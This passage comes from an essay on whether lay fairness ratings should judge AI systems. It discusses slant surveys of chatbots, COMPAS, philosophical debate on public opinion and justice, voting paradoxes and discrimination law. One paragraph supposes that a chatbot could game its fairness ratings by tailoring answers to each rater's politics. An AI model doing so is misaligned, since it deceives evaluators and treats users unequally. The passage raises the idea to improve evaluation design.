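Both answers have the same majority label and the same percentage. Only the separate counts show that three quarters of the Muslim raters objected to the first answer. A developer who trained a model on either summary would have no reason to change it.

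Averages of political slant have a similar problem, because left and right have opposite signs. An answer that Democrats find slanted to the right and Republicans find equally slanted to the left averages zero, the same as an answer nobody finds slanted. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall report the parties separately, which distinguishes the two cases.

### The four tests applied to generated output

The slant surveys do better on the first test, separating systems, than many surveys about decision models. Participants could tell OpenAI's models from Google's without learning any formula. But the surveys did not ask people to choose between two definitions of fairness, such as matching an occupation's make-up and showing groups equally. A panel that only rated pictures of chief executives for bias would mix those definitions, because some raters would compare the pictures with the real world and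 others with an ideal.

There is less evidence about whether ratings are stable over time. In the first slant study, participants rated the models from Elon Musk's company xAI as the second most left-leaning. In the late-summer round, participants rated its model Grok as the most left-leaning. Companies had released new models in the meantime, so the answers, the raters or both may have changed. An evaluator could separate these effects by repeating some old answers word for word in each new survey.

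In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), 354 Americans rated news articles for bias in a single session. Their average ratings did not drift from the first article to the sixth, even though average reading time fell from 176 to 104 seconds. A steady average does not mean that each person would give the same article the same rating a week later.

People also need to rate answers without knowing who wrote them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. Using a model as the grader doesn't remove this problem. In research described by the University of Zurich, Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models make 192,000 assessments of texts on 24 controversial topics. They found biased judgments only when the models were told who had supposedly written a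 text.

Rater agreement most strongly supports using lay fairness ratings when groups with opposing interests see the same fault, as Democrats and Republicans did with left-wing slant. The support is weaker for bias between users, where even attentive raters differed by nearly a point on a five-point scale.

The fourth test needs adjusting for text, because rewording a chatbot's answer changes the thing being evaluated. The equivalent worry is that more cautious wording will raise ratings even when the substance does not improve. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to be neutral, the models used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". One neutral answer also set out strong arguments on both sides of the death penalty, which is a substantive improvement, but the ratings do not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the tone.

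Neutral answers can also be bad. In 2024, Gemini declined to say whether Musk's internet memes or Hitler had harmed society more. In later tests by The Washington Post, described in Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, Gemini was the only chatbot to present both sides of whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources. Hall accepts that some facts and principles should outweigh perceptions of slant. A developer who tried only to raise the ratings would have no reason to make those exceptions.

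A chatbot could also raise its ratings by adapting to the rater. Models already change their political answers when they infer who is asking, so one could learn to give Democrats and Republicans different answers that each group sees as neutral. Both groups' ratings would improve even though the model treated them less alike. Showing every rater the same answers, as the slant surveys did, prevents this during an evaluation but does not reveal how the model answers in private conversations.

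Evaluators could measure the effect of tone by adding a sentence about the issue's complexity to some answers and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. If the longer versions got better ratings, developers could raise their scores by adding such a sentence.

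## Arguments over whether lay judgment should decide

Better surveys could make fairness ratings more stable and harder to inflate, but a court or bank would still need a reason to follow them. Philosophers debated what public opinion can tell us about justice long before researchers asked the public to rate algorithms, and much of that debate applies here.

### Three reasons to follow the public

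Srivastava and colleagues would let people's own idea of fairness decide because algorithmic predictions affect people's lives. They add that philosophy offers no simple, widely accepted principle that would settle the matter. These are good reasons to ask people what they think, but they don't show that people's answers are correct.

In *Who cares what the people think?* (Baderin, Busen and colleagues, 2018), the political philosopher David Miller defends a more developed argument against four critics. He rejects what he calls the Armchair View, that philosophers can work out what justice means just by consulting their own understanding of the word. Philosophers who do this disagree with each other, and they tend to adjust their intuitions to fit theories they already hold. Philosophers are also unrepresentative of the public. In the American figures Miller cites, 80 per cent called themselves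 liberal, compared with 18 per cent of the public. The computer scientists who design fairness criteria may be just as unrepresentative.

Miller therefore uses popular beliefs to test his theory, similar to Deutsch's, that equality, need and desert each apply in different settings. The theory predicts that people who share out resources among strangers will reward good performance. They do, but they also lean towards equal shares, which the theory did not predict. Miller responded by distinguishing two kinds of equality. Acquaintances may split a restaurant bill equally only as a convenient default, because working out who owes what isn't worth the trouble, while a couple may do it because they see each other as equals.

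The finding that demographic parity best matched people's judgments has two possible explanations. Participants who saw ten small pictures may have believed in equal rates of flagging, or they may have fallen back on equality because anything else was hard to work out. An evaluator would have good reason to follow judgments based on that belief, but much less reason to follow judgments that only reflect the difficulty of the task.

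The third argument, from legitimacy, is that people may be entitled to a say in the rules that govern them even if they have no special insight into fairness. Lima and colleagues similarly want developers and regulators to consider lay expectations, because fairness involves negotiating between competing values and interests.

Swift (1999), in *Public Opinion and Political Philosophy*, distinguishes this argument from Miller's. He denies that popular opinion does much to make a principle of justice correct, but accepts that it can matter for legitimacy or feasibility. For example, voters can legitimately choose an unfair tax, and a fair tax may fail because nobody will pay it.

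Legitimacy also depends on who takes part and how. A hundred anonymous crowdworkers have no authority to speak for defendants in Broward County, even if their ratings are stable. The argument from legitimacy supports giving defendants and other residents real influence over the choice of fairness criterion, which is much harder than running a survey.

### Popular opinion can be wrong

Slavery was unjust even where most people supported it. This is a problem for the view that public opinion determines what justice is, rather than providing evidence about it. The obvious solution is to count only opinions that are free of prejudice and factual mistakes.

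Alice Baderin, one of Miller's critics, objects to this solution with an analogy from the philosopher David Enoch. People change the battery in a watch so that it shows the right time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, they would have no reason to change the battery. Similarly, an evaluator who discards the answers of people who think banks should decide loans by gender relies on a standard of fairness that did not come from the panel. Discarding those answers may be right, but it means the panel is not the final authority.

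Miller replies that people's deeper principles can correct their particular judgments. For example, someone who supports high pay for managers because it makes them work harder should reconsider if high pay turns out not to have that effect. Baderin answers that people often start with a conclusion and then look for a principle to support it. In a British study, opponents of inheritance tax said that it took money from people who had worked hard for it. When researchers pointed out that the heirs had not earned the money, participants kept their opinion and found another reason, such as that the family as a whole deserved it.

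A participant's stated reason therefore does not reliably show which principle led to a choice. The choice alone does not show it either because, as Swift points out, different principles can lead to the same judgment. One person might call an algorithm discriminatory because it flags more black defendants than white ones. Another might call it discriminatory because she thinks the police arrest too many black people, but she would not object to unequal flags based on accurate records.

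Majorities can also endorse unfairness to minorities. When the US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, most Americans disapproved of such marriages. A vote on fairness criteria could have a similar problem. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flagged people in group A far more often, but equalising the rates would add false flags in group B. If nine tenths of voters belong to group B, they can keep the original model to protect themselves.

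### Self-interest and the sense of fairness

People who passed an algorithm's test rated the algorithm as fairer than people who failed it did, and research on bargaining has found the same tendency in legal and pay disputes. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, call it a self-serving bias and say it arises because people evaluate the evidence selectively.

In a 1993 experiment, 160 students read the same file about a motorcycle accident in which the injured rider wanted $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned each student the role of plaintiff or defendant and asked what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) report in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* that the plaintiffs' average answer was $17,709 higher than the defendants'. This is a large difference for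 a case that an expert valued at $30,560. A later laboratory study, *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, replicated the bias. Babcock and Loewenstein also found it in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where it contributed to strikes.

Warning people about the bias does not help. They expect their opponents to show it but believe they are immune. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had more success by asking business students to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent.

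But predicting an award is different from judging what is fair. Stark and Milyavsky gave a similar instruction to some of 468 law students acting as lawyers in the same case. The instruction reduced the bias in their predictions, but the bias in their fairness judgments persisted, possibly because a judge's ruling can prove a prediction wrong but can't do the same to an opinion about fairness.

Miller advises discounting self-interested beliefs and looking at what people say when their own interests are not immediately involved. *Egocentric Norm Adoption* (Neuber, 2021) suggests that bias can remain even then. Participants divided points between two other people and had to choose between fairness norms, such as equal shares and shares that reflected each person's contribution. Their choices could not affect their own earnings, because each group decided for the next group in a circle. Yet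 participants favoured the norm that would have benefited someone in their own role. Those who said they often tried to see other people's perspectives were less biased.

Personal interests may still influence the judgments of a panel of outsiders. For example, homeowners with good credit might prefer a lending criterion that suits people like them, even when they are judging a bank they will never use.

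Neuber cites an experiment in which the bias in fairness judgments was no longer statistically significant when people learned their role only after reading the case. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Evaluators could use this method with invented groups, but people already know their own race, sex and income.

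Discounting everyone with a stake would also discard relevant knowledge. A benefit claimant has an interest in how a welfare model is designed, but she also knows what happens to a family when the money stops.

### Judgments revised after reflection

Defenders of lay judgment can reply that these objections mostly concern first reactions, and that judgments people have thought about and revised carry more weight. Rawls called the method for reaching such judgments reflective equilibrium. It means moving back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, and revising either until they support each other (Baderin, 2017, *Reflective equilibrium*).

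Suppose a participant believes that a court should apply the same risk threshold to everyone, and also that people who would not reoffend should face the same chance of detention whatever their group. The evaluator shows her groups C and D from the earlier example, where equalising the false positive rates could mean detaining low-risk people in group D while releasing people with the same risk in group C. She now has to give up one of her beliefs or limit it to certain uses. Her answer is better evidence than her first reaction because she has seen what she would have to give up.

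Baderin argues that the public should supply judgments about cases and leave philosophers to reconcile them with principles. Ordinary people rarely have a theory to defend, so their judgments test a theory more independently than philosophers' judgments do. They also rarely hold anything as structured as a philosophical principle, and their general views often conflict with their judgments about cases. In one study she describes, people denied that anyone could deserve extra rewards for lucky talents, but when they read about specific talented people, they tended to say those people deserved them.

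If Baderin is right, evaluators should ask people to judge decisions rather than choose a formula. The comprehension surveys also support this. Miller would give more weight to people's principles, which favours asking them about criteria. Under Baderin's approach, however, experts still have to decide which criterion the judgments support, so the public's judgments serve only as evidence for that choice.

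Few of the studies of algorithms collected judgments that people had reflected on. Srivastava and colleagues required participants to explain each choice, which probably encouraged some thought, but did not show them the drawbacks of the criterion they seemed to follow. The four-country survey tested whether people understood the criteria, which is necessary for reflection but not sufficient. In the study of multiplicity, participants answered the same questions before and after learning something new, so they could at least revise their views.

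The negotiating teams in *EARN Fairness* and the participation council in Amsterdam came closest, because both discussed the issue and gave reasons. But neither had to choose between incompatible criteria after seeing whom each would harm.

Reflection may not produce agreement either. Baderin notes that political compromises often depend on leaving deep disagreements hidden, and that reflective equilibrium tends to expose them. An evaluator who collected only considered judgments would still have to combine them.

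### How majority votes can contradict each other

Suppose a panel has three groups of equal size, and each person ranks demographic parity (D), equalised odds (E) and predictive parity (P).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | D | E | P |
| Group 2 | E | P | D |
| Group 3 | P | D | E |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer D to E, groups 1 and 2 prefer E to P, and groups 2 and 3 prefer P to D. Each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though every individual's ranking is consistent. Whichever criterion the evaluator adopts, two thirds of the panel would prefer one particular alternative to it.

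The organiser could then decide the result by choosing which criterion to leave out of the first vote, because that criterion always wins. If the panel first votes between D and E, D wins and then loses to P. If it starts with E and P, the final winner is D, and if it starts with P and D, the final winner is E.

A survey that recorded only first choices would show a three-way tie and miss the cycle. Cycles may be uncommon. If many people ranked three options at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle about 9 per cent of the time. But the conflict between fairness criteria can return when people's rankings are combined, even if everyone understands the criteria and has thought carefully about them.

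### Arrow's theorem and the ways round it

Changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options and at least two voters, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers D to E, the group ranks D above E.
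- **Independence:** how the group ranks D against E depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of P.
- **No dictator:** no single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting meets the three conditions but can produce a cycle. The Borda count, which the food-donation project used, always produces a consistent ranking but violates independence. In the earlier example with five people, the school narrowly beat the shelter, with the clinic far behind. Without the clinic on the list, the shelter would have won by three votes to two, although nobody had changed their mind about either. An evaluator who uses the Borda count could change the winning fairness criterion by adding an unpopular one to the list.

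Arrow's theorem applies to a committee of experts as much as to a lay panel, so it is not a reason to prefer experts. In either case, whoever combines the answers must decide which of the theorem's conditions to relax.

One solution is to collect ratings instead of rankings, because ratings can show how strongly people feel. Suppose group 1 rates D, E and P at 7, 6 and 1 out of 7, group 2 rates them at 1, 7 and 4, and group 3 rates them at 4, 3 and 7. The rankings are the same as before, but E now wins with 16 points, against 12 for each of the others. Adding ratings works only if a 6 means the same thing to everyone. Conservatives gave higher average ratings than liberals in the bail survey, so a total could partly reflect how people use the scale. People who knew how the evaluator would use their ratings could also exaggerate them.

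Majority voting can also settle the question when the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. A majority will then prefer the middle person's favourite to any alternative. How large a gap to tolerate is a question of this kind. If five people want limits of 0, 5, 9, 15 and 30 percentage points, a limit of 9 would beat any other in a two-way vote.

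Fairness criteria have no such natural order, though a panel's preferences may happen to follow one. If group 3 ranked the criteria P, E, D, nobody would put E last, and E would beat both D and P. Discussion might bring people closer to such a pattern, but evaluators cannot assume it will.

A panel could also pick a shortlist or a single winner instead of producing a full ranking. Someone else would then have to make the final choice from a shortlist. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any rule that picks one of three or more options without using chance or letting one person always decide, people can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences. A bank's customers might do so if they knew which criterion would get them more loans.

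### What discrimination law rules out

The law rules out some options regardless of lay opinion. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore could not equalise error rates on a hiring test by setting a separate cutoff for each race, even if every applicant approved.

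American law also recognises disparate impact, where a neutral practice excludes far more of one group and the employer cannot show that the job requires it. Employers therefore have a reason to compare selection rates, the same quantities that demographic parity compares, but the law does not require the rates to be equal. A presidential order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it did not repeal the statute, so workers can still sue.

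Constitutional law makes it very hard for a court to use different risk thresholds for black and white defendants. The rules on sex are less strict. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court accepted that COMPAS could use a defendant's sex to make its scores more accurate.

European Union law distinguishes direct discrimination, such as treating someone worse because of her sex, from indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. It can rarely defend direct discrimination by sex or race. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had allowed insurers to charge men and women different premiums based on statistics. An insurer may therefore have to charge men and women with the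 same risk score the same price, even when that score corresponds to different levels of risk for each sex.

Neither legal system makes a general choice between equalised odds and predictive parity. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but does not name a fairness criterion. Lay judgment could therefore inform that choice, within legal limits that a panel cannot change.

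### Four roles for lay judgment

Lay judgment could have more or less authority over the remaining choices.

| Role | What people decide | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole target | How fair each system is | Their ratings can reflect things no formula measures | Developers can raise the score without changing decisions |
| Tie-breaker | Which permitted criterion to use | Evaluators can then measure fairness from records | Someone else decides what is permitted |
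| Veto | Whether to reject a system | Affected people can stop a system they find unacceptable | The alternative may be worse |
| One of two checks | Whether a system that passes an audit also seems fair | A high rating cannot excuse a failed audit | Someone still has to choose the audit's criterion |

The first role gives ratings more authority than the arguments support. Majorities can be unjust, and self-interest affects even people who think they are neutral, so public opinion doesn't determine what is fair or track it closely enough to justify that role.

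As a tie-breaker, a panel would compare versions of a model that meet different permitted criteria and choose one criterion. Evaluators would then apply it to the records of decisions, so a bank could no longer raise its score with a courteous letter. The panel's choice would still depend on how evaluators described the options, but they could repeat the exercise with other panels and descriptions before fixing the criterion.

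Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, suggest aligning fairness with the views of the people affected, as far as those views are reasonable. They think it unreasonable, for example, to impose equality that makes every group worse off, especially if the groups reject it. In one of their examples, ten people have 40 units of food and each needs five to survive. Everyone would die if the food were shared equally, but eight could survive if it were shared unequally.

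Hertweck and colleagues also argue that group criteria are not theories of justice, which describe who should ideally get what. Group criteria are used to check whether a system's departures from that ideal fall more heavily on some groups. A panel choosing a criterion for emergency aid would therefore first have to decide whether aid should go to the people in greatest need, and only then how errors in allocating it should be distributed across groups.

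A veto fits the argument from legitimacy best, because people don't need to understand equalised odds to refuse a system that would search their bank records. But a veto favours whatever is already in place. When Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check, the screening went back to caseworkers with biases of their own. Requiring a majority for a veto also leaves minorities unprotected, while giving every affected group a veto may let some groups block a system that would help others.

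In a paper for a September 2026 conference, Lindermayr and colleagues propose the fourth role. The formal checks would cover every stage from data to decision and hold organisations accountable, while perceived fairness affects whether people trust and accept the system. Requiring both is safer than averaging them, because with an average a pleasant interface could make up for a poor audit.

The proposal does not remove the conflict between criteria. COMPAS would have passed a formal check based on Northpointe's measure and failed one based on ProPublica's before anyone asked defendants for their assessments. Lindermayr and colleagues also have not yet said how high people's assessments must be or whose should count.

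People tend to rate algorithms as less fair than humans, so under a fixed pass mark a welfare office might have to reject a model that made the same decisions as its staff, or even slightly better ones. Asking claimants to compare the model with the current process would avoid this, provided they could also say that both were unfair.
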